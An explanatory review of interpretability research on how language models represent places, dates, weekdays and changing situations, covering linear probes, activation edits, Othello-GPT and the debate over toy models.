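| Neuron | Kind | Largest rise in loss | Tenth-largest rise | What the tokens mostly are |
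|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7573, layer 20 | space | 2.11 | 1.76 | codes for types of climate |
| 7423, layer 20 | space | 1.97 | 1.07 | the word "Europe" |
| 9387, layer 18 | time | 2.25 | 1.25 | titles of songs and albums, mostly early 1990s |
| 3610, layer 19 | time | 1.08 | 0.81 | titles of songs and albums |

These are big effects for one neuron out of roughly 350,000, but they are the ten worst cases for each neuron. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report an average effect or compare these four neurons with others. It's also somewhat unclear what the neurons represent. For neuron 7573, seven of the ten tokens are codes for tropical climates, two are parts of temperatures and one is a month. A neuron for tropical heat would produce this list as readily as a neuron for latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call such neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial and temporal features, which seems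 too strong, because the neurons only show that it uses something correlated with place and time.

### Moving a city

*More than Correlation* edited the coordinates themselves, but in GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion) rather than Llama-2. It used the same method that Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, gradient descent on a probe's error.

In one test on GPT-Neo, the researchers moved the model's representation of Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. They then used a separate classifier, which they had trained on the model's last layer, to predict the country. Its scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its prediction.

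Another test checked whether GPT-Neo's next word was the correct country after a prompt stating that a city "is located in the country of". Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points when the researchers took 80 steps towards the city's true coordinates, and fell to nearly zero when they took 80 steps away from them. They suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best.

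The size of the edits offers a simpler explanation. At least for a linear probe with squared error, the gradient grows with the error, so steps away from the target get larger while steps towards it get smaller. After 80 steps away, the vector may be far from anything the model normally produces, and large damage of any kind would ruin its answers. The researchers compared their edits with random noise in the classifier test, but report no such comparison for next-word predictions.

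Even if an edit that raised the latitude moved the model's answers north, that would not settle whether the model has a map. If the model stored only countries, the same edit would strengthen "Norway" and weaken "Chile", which would also move the answers north.

Relations between objects seem easier to steer. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), edits towards "above" succeeded in 100 of 100 cases. But each edit added a vector at the last token before the answer, where it may simply have made the word "above" more likely.

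### Moving a date

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, came closest to the Othello experiment. They asked Llama-2-13b for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and recorded its answers and its activations at the last token of each name. They used partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few directions along which the activations vary most closely with the answers. Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space predicted the model's answers with an R² of 0.91.

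They edited the activations by moving them along one direction at a time, then asked the model again. They tested edit strengths from −1 to 1. These are some of its answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902.

| Edit strength | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Direction 5 | Direction 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 1980 | 1980 | 2012 | 1929 |
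| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1935 | 1958 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1934 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1887 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1902 | 1858 | 1880 | 1906 |

The model clearly uses something that lies along these directions. A larger edit along them tends to give a later year, but not by a predictable amount. Heinzerling and Inui score their edits with a rank correlation, which measures only the order of the answers. The correlation was 0.98 for direction 5, and also 0.98 for an edit that raised the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

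A strong enough push along any of the six directions makes the model give a later birth year. If the model stored birth years along one line, a single direction should be enough. The six directions may overlap, but across properties and models, Heinzerling and Inui needed two to six dimensions to capture nearly all the numeric information they could decode.

### A date on a curve

Several dimensions would make sense if dates lay on a curve. Here is an invented example with two. Count time in steps of five years from 1995, so that t = (year − 1995)/5, and suppose that a model stores the date of a song as

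(x₁, x₂) = (t, t²)

Three facts about the date can then each be calculated from a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant. For the two yes/no questions, a positive total means yes.

| Year | (x₁, x₂) | Year: 1995 + 5x₁ | Before 1980: −3 − x₁ | In the 1990s: 1 − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | (−4, 16) | 1975 | 1 | −15 |
| 1985 | (−2, 4) | 1985 | −1 | −3 |
| 1995 | (0, 0) | 1995 | −3 | 1 |
| 2005 | (2, 4) | 2005 | −5 | −3 |

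Every other decade has its own weighted sum. For the 1970s, it is −8x₁ − x₂ − 15.

A straight line would be enough for the year and for "before 1980", but "in the 1990s" is readable only because the curve bends. With x₁ alone, the score for 1995 is always the average of the scores for 1985 and 2005, so it can't be positive while both of those are negative.

The direction x₁ still gives the year exactly, but moving along it doesn't properly change the date, so an accurate linear probe can supply a poor direction for editing. Suppose a song from 1995 is at (0, 0). Adding 2 to x₁ moves it to (2, 0), where the year comes out as 2005 but the score for "in the 1990s" is still positive. A consistent edit has to follow the curve to (2, 4).

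### Letting the data choose the labels

Nanda found the right labels for Othello by studying a neuron. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, automates the search for quantities such as dates. Instead of taking the label as given, his *Manifold Probe* looks for the label and the weights together. ("Manifold" here means a curve or surface in activation space.)

The method assumes that the activation x for a work with release date z is a sum,

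x = φ(z) + everything else about the work

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The f's are functions of the date, and the u's are the directions that carry them. In the example above, f₁ is t and f₂ is t². The probe finds them as follows:

1. Search for a function f and weights w such that the weighted sum w·x + b predicts f(z) as well as possible. The function can be any smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. The fit minimises Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)²dz, where the last two terms penalise large weights and sharp bends. The function must have mean zero and mean square one, because otherwise f = 0 would win.
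2. Repeat the search, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. For each function, regress the activations on it to find its direction u.

The weights w and the direction u can differ because w has to pick out f while cancelling everything else in the activation, whereas u is the average shift in the activation when f changes.

The worry about relabelling is more serious for a method that chooses its own labels, because it could easily find some that work by chance. Modell guards against this with the penalty on bends and by scoring each function on a held-out half of the data. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets with Llama-2-7b, keeping 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States.

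For release dates, the most readable function was almost exactly the year, so the search did no better than an ordinary probe. For places, the best function was more readable than either latitude or longitude, and three functions stood out. Latitude and longitude are apparently not the most natural labels for Llama-2's places, although they already worked fairly well, unlike black and white in Othello.

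Modell also combined the leading functions into new ones that are close to zero over most of their range. Five functions of time became features that roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Many of the 32 functions of location became features that each correspond to a single US state. The time features have an R² of only 0.34 to 0.44, compared with 0.79 for Gurnee and Tegmark's probe, which predicted the year itself from the same model.

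This step favours localised features by design, so it would produce bumps even from the smooth waves that Karkada and colleagues predict. The bumps often coincide with states, which is more informative than their existence. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's idea of a mesh of reference points, but it fits a plain list of states equally well. The probe also assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else about it. This is false for music, because musical styles vary by decade, so part of the curve may reflect style.

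#### Steering along the curve

To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added a multiple of the fitted position for a target year z at the last token of a title,

x ← x + α·φ(z), with α = 100

and let the model complete a prompt about the release date. He used three functions per layer and 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. With 32 layers and 70 target years, that makes 2,240 edits per work and over three million in all. An edit counted as effective to the extent that the model gave probability to years within two years of the target.

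Edits worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. They became much less effective after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 on. The model still output a valid year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. The edits' effectiveness varied a good deal with the target year, and Modell claims only "some success". Edits to Othello-GPT are far more reliable, with about one wrong move in 20 cases.

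An α of 100 is also a very large edit. By Modell's formulas, φ(z) is as large as the average shift that a date produces in the activations, so the edit adds about a hundred times the normal signal. He compared the edited runs with unedited ones, but not with edits along a straight line for the year. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but it can't show that following the curve works better than a straight line.

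### What "linear" can still mean

A date represented as a point on a curve has no single direction, so it doesn't fit Elhage and colleagues' definition of a linear representation, even though a weighted sum can recover every fact in the example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark are co-authors.

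They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its coordinates can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A map of places could in principle be split into latitude and longitude, two ordinary features, but the date curve can't be split because x₁ determines x₂.

Engels and colleagues' main example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. They found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar features of sparse autoencoders. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 right and Llama got 29. At the token for the day, they replaced that day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

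In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. So two dimensions hold nearly all the information about the day that the model uses in this task. This is stronger causal evidence than anyone has for Llama-2's places or dates. The edits stopped working once the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt, which happens in layers 15 to 17. Similar copying may explain why Modell's edits to titles fail after layer 15.

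Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that Elhage and colleagues' definition, which he had helped to write, conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning. Olah thinks the second claim is much deeper. He argues that the Othello results still support it, because a researcher who asks about one fixed property will find a direction for it even if that property is a single point on a curve.

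By this standard, a straight line is a poor format for dates. If 1980 and 2010 lay at different distances along one ray from the origin, a weak signal for 2010 would look the same as a strong one for 1980. The model would need a second dimension to represent the date separately from the strength of the signal.

Engels and colleagues accept the distinction in a later version of their paper, where they describe their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace, but nonlinear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Usage remains inconsistent. Heinzerling and Inui call any low-dimensional subspace a "direction", while *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as one direction per concept and cites Gurnee and Tegmark for it.

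The hypothesis holds up as a claim about what weighted sums can read from a model, since they recover dates, decades and positions from Llama-2 fairly well. It holds up less well as a claim that each feature is a single direction. Weekdays are the clearest counterexample, and dates are probably another. The first claim is also easier to satisfy. If dates lie along a curve, a weighted sum can read more functions of the date when the curve bends through more dimensions, so a successful linear probe reveals less about how the model stores the date.

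### Is there anything between Tuesday and Wednesday?

Olah suggested testing whether several directions form one continuous feature by checking whether the points between them mean something. For example, a model might represent "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B, where the phrase "very early on" shifted a day's position towards the day before and "very late on" shifted it towards the day after.

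Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that the shifts mean much. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When the researchers pushed a day halfway to its neighbour, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02. A push of the same size along a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

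They also moved the activation around the circle at a steady speed in layer 2. The model's output changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly in between. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed at the angle of one of them and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre. This fits Olah's condition that length represents intensity.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is seven separate states arranged in a ring. They caution that the model's scores for the names of the days produce a good part of the steps, and that weekdays are discrete to begin with. Years may behave differently, since Modell's dataset has works from throughout its 70 years, whereas a curve fitted to the seven weekdays has no data between them. But a smoothed curve can hide clusters, and some of Modell's features do separate decades. The answer for Popper's birth year also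 moved in jumps, but it had to, because the model must name a single year. Measuring how sharply later layers respond at each point along the date curve would help show whether years are also separate states, but Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities to future work.

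## Do language models track a changing situation as Othello-GPT tracks a board?

The places, dates and weekdays that researchers have found in Llama-2 and similar models stay the same however a text continues, whereas an Othello board changes with every move. The closest counterpart in language is *state tracking*, or *entity tracking*, which means working out what is true after a text has described a series of changes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, test it with stories about objects in boxes. Here is an invented example:

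| Sentence | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in Box A, the spoon is in Box B, the candle is in Box C. | coin | spoon | candle |
| Move the coin from Box A to Box B. | empty | spoon, coin | candle |
| Remove the candle from Box C. | empty | spoon, coin | empty |
| Put the ring into Box B. | empty | spoon, coin, ring | empty |

If the text continues "Box B contains the", a language model can find the answer in two ways. It can keep a full state, updating the contents of every box as it reads, much as Othello-GPT has a whole board in its residual stream at each move. Or it can leave the sentences as they are and look up the relevant ones when the question arrives. Probes and edits should give different results for the two strategies:

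| Test | Full state at each position | Lookup on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe just before the question | finds the contents of every box | finds little more than which objects the text mentions |
| Linear probe after "Box B contains the" | still finds every box | finds only Box B |
| Replacing the vector at the end of the last change | should alter the answer for every box | should have a limited effect |

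The strategies also differ in how much the model has to store and how often it has to search. A full state takes up room at every position, even for boxes that never come up again. Othello-GPT has room for this because its board has only 192 features, but a novel may have hundreds of people and objects. Lookup stores each fact once, next to the words that state it, and attention heads can search all the earlier positions at the same time. But the model has to repeat the search for every question, whereas Tang and colleagues point out that a full state gives immediate access to any box.

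### Language models trained on Othello

One way to connect Othello-GPT with language models is to train language models on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the last three with 7 billion parameters, on the games from the original Othello-GPT paper. They trained each model both from scratch and from weights pretrained on ordinary text.

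On the full set of random games, every model's most probable move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With fewer games, pretraining on text usually made the models worse. After 200,000 random games, Llama-2's error rate was 33.4% with pretraining and 16.9% without it.

Yuan and Søgaard then took the last-layer vectors of two models at the same points in the same games and fitted a linear map to bring one model's vectors as close as possible to the other's. The cosine similarity of the aligned vectors was between 69% and 93%, and between 73% and 97% with a method that finds the map without using information about which vectors belong together. They describe their results as "considerably stronger evidence" for a world model than the earlier probes.

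This is hard to accept, because the comparison doesn't check either model against the true board. Each model had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games its top move was illegal 27 to 38% of the time. The models are very unlikely to have represented the board accurately, yet their vectors still aligned well. The comparison also uses the last layer, where edits to Othello-GPT's board representation no longer change its moves. Two models that make similar predictions might have similar vectors there whether or not they represent the board.

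In example positions, Yuan and Søgaard also found that the vector for the predicted square was most similar to that of an adjacent square. This suggests that the models learned something about the board's layout, but not that they track who owns each disc. Neither measure tests for a linear board state, so it is still unknown whether a general-purpose model that plays chess or Othello from text has a linear board and uses it. To find out, researchers would need to train a mine/theirs probe on such a model, then make edits like those Karvonen made to Chess-GPT, which had learned only chess.

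### Beakers and text adventures

Research on state in language models began before Othello-GPT. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, which have an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes the continuation. They fine-tuned the models on two kinds of text. One describes the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other comes from text adventures in which a player opens doors, picks up keys and so on.

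They trained a linear probe on the encoder's vectors to recover the state at the end of the text. For each beaker, the probe's input was the vectors for the words that described its initial contents. The table gives the percentage of beakers or other entities whose final state the probe recovered in full, and the percentage of texts for which it recovered the state of every entity.

| Source of the prediction | Beakers | Whole state, beakers | Adventure entities | Whole state, adventures |
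|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

T5 did almost as well on single entities without fine-tuning, so most of this ability came from its training on ordinary text. But the decoded state is much less accurate than Othello-GPT's board. If we use the best of the last three rows as the floor in Garg's formula, the probe on T5 recovers 83% of the possible improvement for adventure entities and only 30% for beakers.

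In the beaker texts, each beaker's state was stored in the words about that beaker. A probe that read the words about a different beaker did barely better than always guessing the most common final state. In the adventures, reading the words about a different entity lowered the probe's score by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so the information there was more spread out.

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the decoder uses these vectors. They took two texts with the same beakers, where the first text emptied the first beaker and the second text emptied the second. When they ran the model on the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If the vectors carry the state, the decoder should behave as if both beakers were empty, which neither text describes. T5's next instruction fitted that situation 75.4% of the time, compared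 with 37.9% and 29.1% in the unedited runs. For BART the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. So the models use the state in these vectors. However, the edit replaced whole vectors, so it didn't show that the models use the directions the probe found.

This comes close to a full state, with each beaker's current contents in its own place. But it depends on the encoder, which reads in both directions, so the vectors for a beaker's description can reflect a later sentence that empties it. In GPT and Llama models, information flows only forwards, so the vectors for an early sentence can't reflect later changes. These models have to store the new contents at a later position or work them out when needed.

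### Keeping a full state with few layers

A model that reads only forwards can track the full state of a situation, but replaying the changes one by one would take one layer per change, as in Othello. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that trained models use a faster method. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 actions, each of which rearranged three or five objects, to output the objects' order after every action.

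Many of the models behaved as if they combined the actions in blocks that double in length with each layer. For the eighth action in a sequence, this would look as follows:

| After layer | Actions combined at the eighth position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 |

At this rate, 100 actions need seven layers instead of 100. The method works because two successive rearrangements can be combined into one, which takes no more space to store than either of them.

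Other models also used a shortcut. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and a model can find out which by counting, without tracking the order. This rules out half the possible orders, and the model then uses doubling blocks to find the right one among the rest. Even models that differed only in the order of their training data could differ in whether they learned the shortcut. Those that didn't learn it generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

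Linear probes could recover the correct order at more and more positions in deeper layers, roughly as expected from the doubling. In models without the shortcut, the probes could not recover whether the number of swaps was odd or even until the last layer, if at all, even though the order determines it.

Li, Guo and Andreas tested how information flows by changing the first action and then restoring the original vectors for a stretch of positions at the start of the sequence. The deeper the layer, the longer the stretch they could restore without affecting the final answer, because later positions already held the necessary information. This fits the doubling method, though they caution that other procedures could produce the same results.

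These models write the full state at every position, but they were trained to output it each time. The result shows that a transformer can maintain a full state efficiently, but Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models do the same with situations described in ordinary language. The doubling method also may not suit Othello. The discs a move flips depend on the board at that point, so there is no obvious short way to summarise the combined effect of several moves without knowing the board they start from.

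The number of layers needed also depends on the type of network. A recurrent network passes a state from each word to the next and can update it within one layer. State-space models also pass a state along a sequence. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) modified one, and it too learned to combine rearrangements with a single layer. They considered it an open question whether such networks would be practical as large language models.

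### Looking up who filled which cup

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the clearest description of lookup. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

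According to their account, the model handles this in four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors for the characters and containers carry labels for their order in the story. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector for "coffee" holds those two labels together with its own, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels reach the last position in the text. Attention heads match them with the labels stored at "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
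4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads use "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and copy it to the last position as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a *lookback*. It works like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the address of a piece of data rather than the data itself.

They tested the account by copying vectors between stories, using 80 cases that the model answered correctly. In one test, the second story had the characters and containers in the opposite order and two new drinks, so the correct answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They copied the vector at the last position from this story into the model's run on the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model always answered "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, the model instead answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Since "beer" is the first drink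 in the original story, the copied vector must have carried "first drink" rather than "tea".

At layer 40, a linear probe trained to read the drink's name at the last position would therefore probably fail, but a probe for the drink's place in the story should succeed, because the model has already identified the answer. As with Othello-GPT, where black and white were the wrong labels for a linear probe, the researcher would need labels that fit the model's encoding.

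The experiment provides strong causal evidence for lookup, but it is a limited test of state tracking because each container is filled once and nothing changes after that. The closest thing to an update is a sentence saying that one character can see the other. The model then does another lookup, which adds information about the observed character to what the observer believes.

### Boxes whose contents change

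Tang and colleagues examined real changes, using stories with seven boxes and up to three objects in each. They trained two sets of linear probes on CodeLlama-13B, reading the last word before the answer. One set predicted which box each object was in, and the other only whether the object was in the box that the question was about. These are their accuracies for objects mentioned in the text:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Chance |
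|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven boxes holds the object, if any | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Whether the object is in the box in question | nearly 0.9 | about 0.5 |

The probes scored at most 0.2 for the full state and about 0.8 for the box in question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy. Other probes identified with high accuracy which objects the text had mentioned. These results are almost exactly what lookup would produce. Probing at the full stop after the last change instead did not work better.

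The low score for the full state might only mean that the labels were wrong, as with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT. The case for lookup therefore also needs evidence from interventions.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model works through the changes one at a time after it reaches the question. If it does, the box's previous contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They found no such order and concluded that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel.

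This works for most of their stories because each description of a change names the object that changes. In the invented example, the last sentence about the coin is enough to show where it is, so the model doesn't need any information about the spoon or the candle. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why their models, unlike those trained on rearrangements, don't build up the state in stages.

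#### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used changes that don't name the objects. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the items in R and S and asks what is in R. A model could store the new contents of both boxes right after the swap. It could also keep the original contents, store a pointer from R to S, and use it to look up the answer when asked about R.

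To find out which, they copied vectors from a run with a different correct answer. Vectors from the full stop after the swap affected the answer for only one of the three boxes, while vectors from the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, and for all three. Some information about the swap is therefore present before the question, but the model does most of the computation afterwards.

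They then identified the attention heads responsible for this. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Three other Gemma and Llama models gave similar results with 40 to 83 heads.

One group of these heads chooses which earlier position to read. A head does this by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at every earlier one, and it reads most from the positions that match best. Oh and Demberg calculated the average query for each box's place in the original list, and shifted a head's query from place i to place j:

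q ← q + μ(j) − μ(i)

where μ(i) is the average query for place i. In Gemma-2-9B, this changed which box's sentence the heads attended to most in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift of the same size. Shifting the keys in the same way also redirected the heads. Shifting the query together with the keys of the original box should make them match again, and it did largely cancel the effect, leaving 12%.

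This linear edit changes the model's behaviour as predicted, as in Othello. But the direction represents a position in the list, and the contents of the box stay with the original word. The evidence is also much weaker in the other models. In Gemma-3-12B, shifting the query changed the main focus no more often than a random shift did. In the two Llama models, shifting the keys produced most of the effect, and shifting both queries and keys did not cancel it.

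Oh and Demberg's main experiments have only one swap. With more swaps, lookup would lose some of its computational advantage over replaying the changes. If the text swapped R and S and then S and T, the rabbit would end up in T, and the model would have to trace T back to S and then S back to R. Each step depends on the one before, so tracing the swaps one at a time would take more layers for each additional swap, as replaying does.

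### A shortcut that removes too much

Tang and colleagues' interventions revealed a flaw in how the models handle removal. When a sentence describes removing the jar from Box 2, the model marks the word "jar" in a way that makes "jar" a less likely answer later, whichever box the question is about. This usually works in their original dataset, where no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

A linear probe could detect an object's removal at both the object's name and the box number, more accurately at the number. Erasing the probe's directions at the name in an early layer brought the object back into the model's answers, but erasing them at the number did not. This is another case where a probe can read information that the model doesn't use.

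From this, Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would get three kinds of story wrong. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the mark at the object's name in the best single layer corrected the mistake.

| Story | Object left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Corrected, CodeLlama-13B | Corrected, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
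| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

A model that kept an accurate list of every box's contents should not make these mistakes. The mistakes are evidence for lookup that doesn't depend on the failed probes, because they appear in the models' answers and editing the models' internals often corrects them. The larger model made far fewer mistakes, especially when the text put the object back, so stronger models may rely on the shortcut less.

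### When does a model write down the whole state?

Language models can represent several related things at once if the prompt calls for it. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B descriptions of fixed arrangements, such as objects on a grid or members of a family. Each prompt ended with a question listing all the names. They trained a linear map on the vectors for the names so that the distance between two names would show whether they were related, and the direction from one to the other would show how.

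In the middle layers, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.8 for whether two names were related and 0.5 to 0.7 for the kind of relation. Both were close to zero for an untrained network. Diego-Simón and colleagues also report that edits in this space shift the model's answers. The whole arrangement is therefore linearly readable, but it is spread over the names rather than stored in one vector, and it becomes less accurate as the number of names grows. Nothing in these descriptions changes, so the result doesn't show that the model would keep such a structure up to date.

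Much of the difference between these studies may come from how much of the situation a model needs to predict what comes next. Othello-GPT has to predict a legal move at every position, and any part of the board may affect which moves are legal. The models that tracked rearrangements had to output the full order each time, and the next instruction in a beaker text could involve any beaker. In the box stories, the model needs the contents of only one box, and only once the question names it. The studies also differ in architecture, model size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate this cause. One way to test it would be to fine-tune a Llama model on box stories in which each next word depends on all the boxes, and then repeat Tang and colleagues' probes for the full state.

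## What did researchers expect toy models to teach, and what has been found in frontier models?

The researchers who studied Othello-GPT's internals mostly wanted to understand larger models. Nanda described two ways a toy model could help. Researchers can build one to isolate a specific question about language models, or they can pick one that resembles language models in general, reverse-engineer as much of it as possible, and hope the lessons carry over. He put his Othello work in the second group. He was betting that transformers share some underlying principles, and didn't expect to find Othello-GPT's particular circuits in GPT-3. He also knew that such bets can fail. He had earlier studied *grokking*, in which a small network suddenly begins to generalise after long training, and came to think it was "just not very relevant to LLMs".

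### How much is Othello like language?

Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts the next token, like the models Nanda cared about. Its task is much harder than modular addition, another common toy problem, because the model has to work out many flips in parallel and players can capture the same disc several times along different lines. Nanda also valued that nobody knew beforehand what the network would learn, so the experiment could prove him wrong.

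Text clearly differs from Othello because it has neither strict rules nor a board that sums up everything relevant so far. Nanda also thought Othello-GPT probably had more parameters than it needed, whereas language models always have fewer than they could use.

Othello-GPT can use about a quarter of its residual stream to represent the board (128 of 512 dimensions, by Nanda's estimate) because it has no other task. A language model has to share its dimensions among everything it might need to predict, so Nanda expected it to build a world model only if it was large enough to have room for one and if doing so substantially improved its predictions.

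A language model can sometimes use simpler tricks instead of a world model. Nanda pointed out that Microsoft's Bing Chat, which impressed people in 2023 by playing legal chess moves, didn't need an internal representation of the board to do so. A model can find a piece by looking up the last move that mentioned it. He also warned that a world model in a language model would be one circuit among many, so an illegal move wouldn't prove that the model had no representation of the board.

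This view is plausible, and it fits the finding that language models often look up a box's contents when asked instead of tracking every box. But it would fit almost any result, because researchers can decide after the fact whether a world model was useful enough to justify the space it takes. To test the view, they would have to estimate in advance how much a representation would improve a model's predictions and how much space it would take.

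Nanda took the original Othello-GPT paper as strong evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model, but he thought the way to find out whether this happens in language models was to study those models directly.

### Three kinds of transfer

A result about Othello-GPT could carry over to a larger model in three senses, which need different evidence:

| What might carry over | In Othello-GPT | In a language model |
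|---|---|---|
| A fact about representation | A weighted sum of activations gives the owner of each disc | Weighted sums also give the variables that this model uses |
| A method | Find the right labels, train a linear probe, edit along its directions and check the output | The same steps find and change other variables |
| A mechanism | Heads that collect the opponent's moves, and neurons that detect lines of discs | Similar heads or neurons do a similar job |

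Nanda expected the first two to hold. One can hold without the other, because a linear probe may work well on a quantity that the model stores along a curve, as Llama-2 probably does with dates.

For the first kind of transfer, Othello-GPT could have provided stronger evidence against the linear representation hypothesis than for it. If it had really used a nonlinear board representation, that one network would have disproved the claim that transformers always store features linearly. Nanda says this would have made him notably more pessimistic about reverse-engineering. Finding a linear representation removed that counterexample, but one more network that fits a general claim supports it only modestly, and Nanda called the result "moderate evidence".

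### The turn away from toy models

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed with the field's progress, including that of its own work, and lists obstacles such as self-repair, which Nanda and colleagues had suspected in Othello-GPT. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, described him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

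The team now judges its research by *proxy tasks*, objective tests on current models that should show whether a method will help make future AI safe. It recommends exploring "robustly useful settings", such as reasoning models or real cases of deception. It leaves out toy models and small language models like GPT-2 Small because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that toy-model projects can be great but wants stronger reasons for starting them.

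The same post counts "linear world models in Othello" among the successes of interpretability, as an example of finding something nobody had thought to look for. The two positions are consistent because the team argues that most findings about a model far from future systems aren't directly useful and mainly show which research methods work. On this account, the Othello work's lasting contribution is the method that uncovered "mine" and "theirs".

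*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post from Stanford, also argues that the field should choose more important problems. It criticises the habit of demonstrating a method on toy problems and hoping that someone else will apply it to something that matters.

#### In defence of toys

The first commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had only considered work that paid off within ten years. The DeepMind team replies to a similar objection in an appendix. It concedes that the objection "might be true", says its members disagree, and wants part of the field to work this way. But it thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it.

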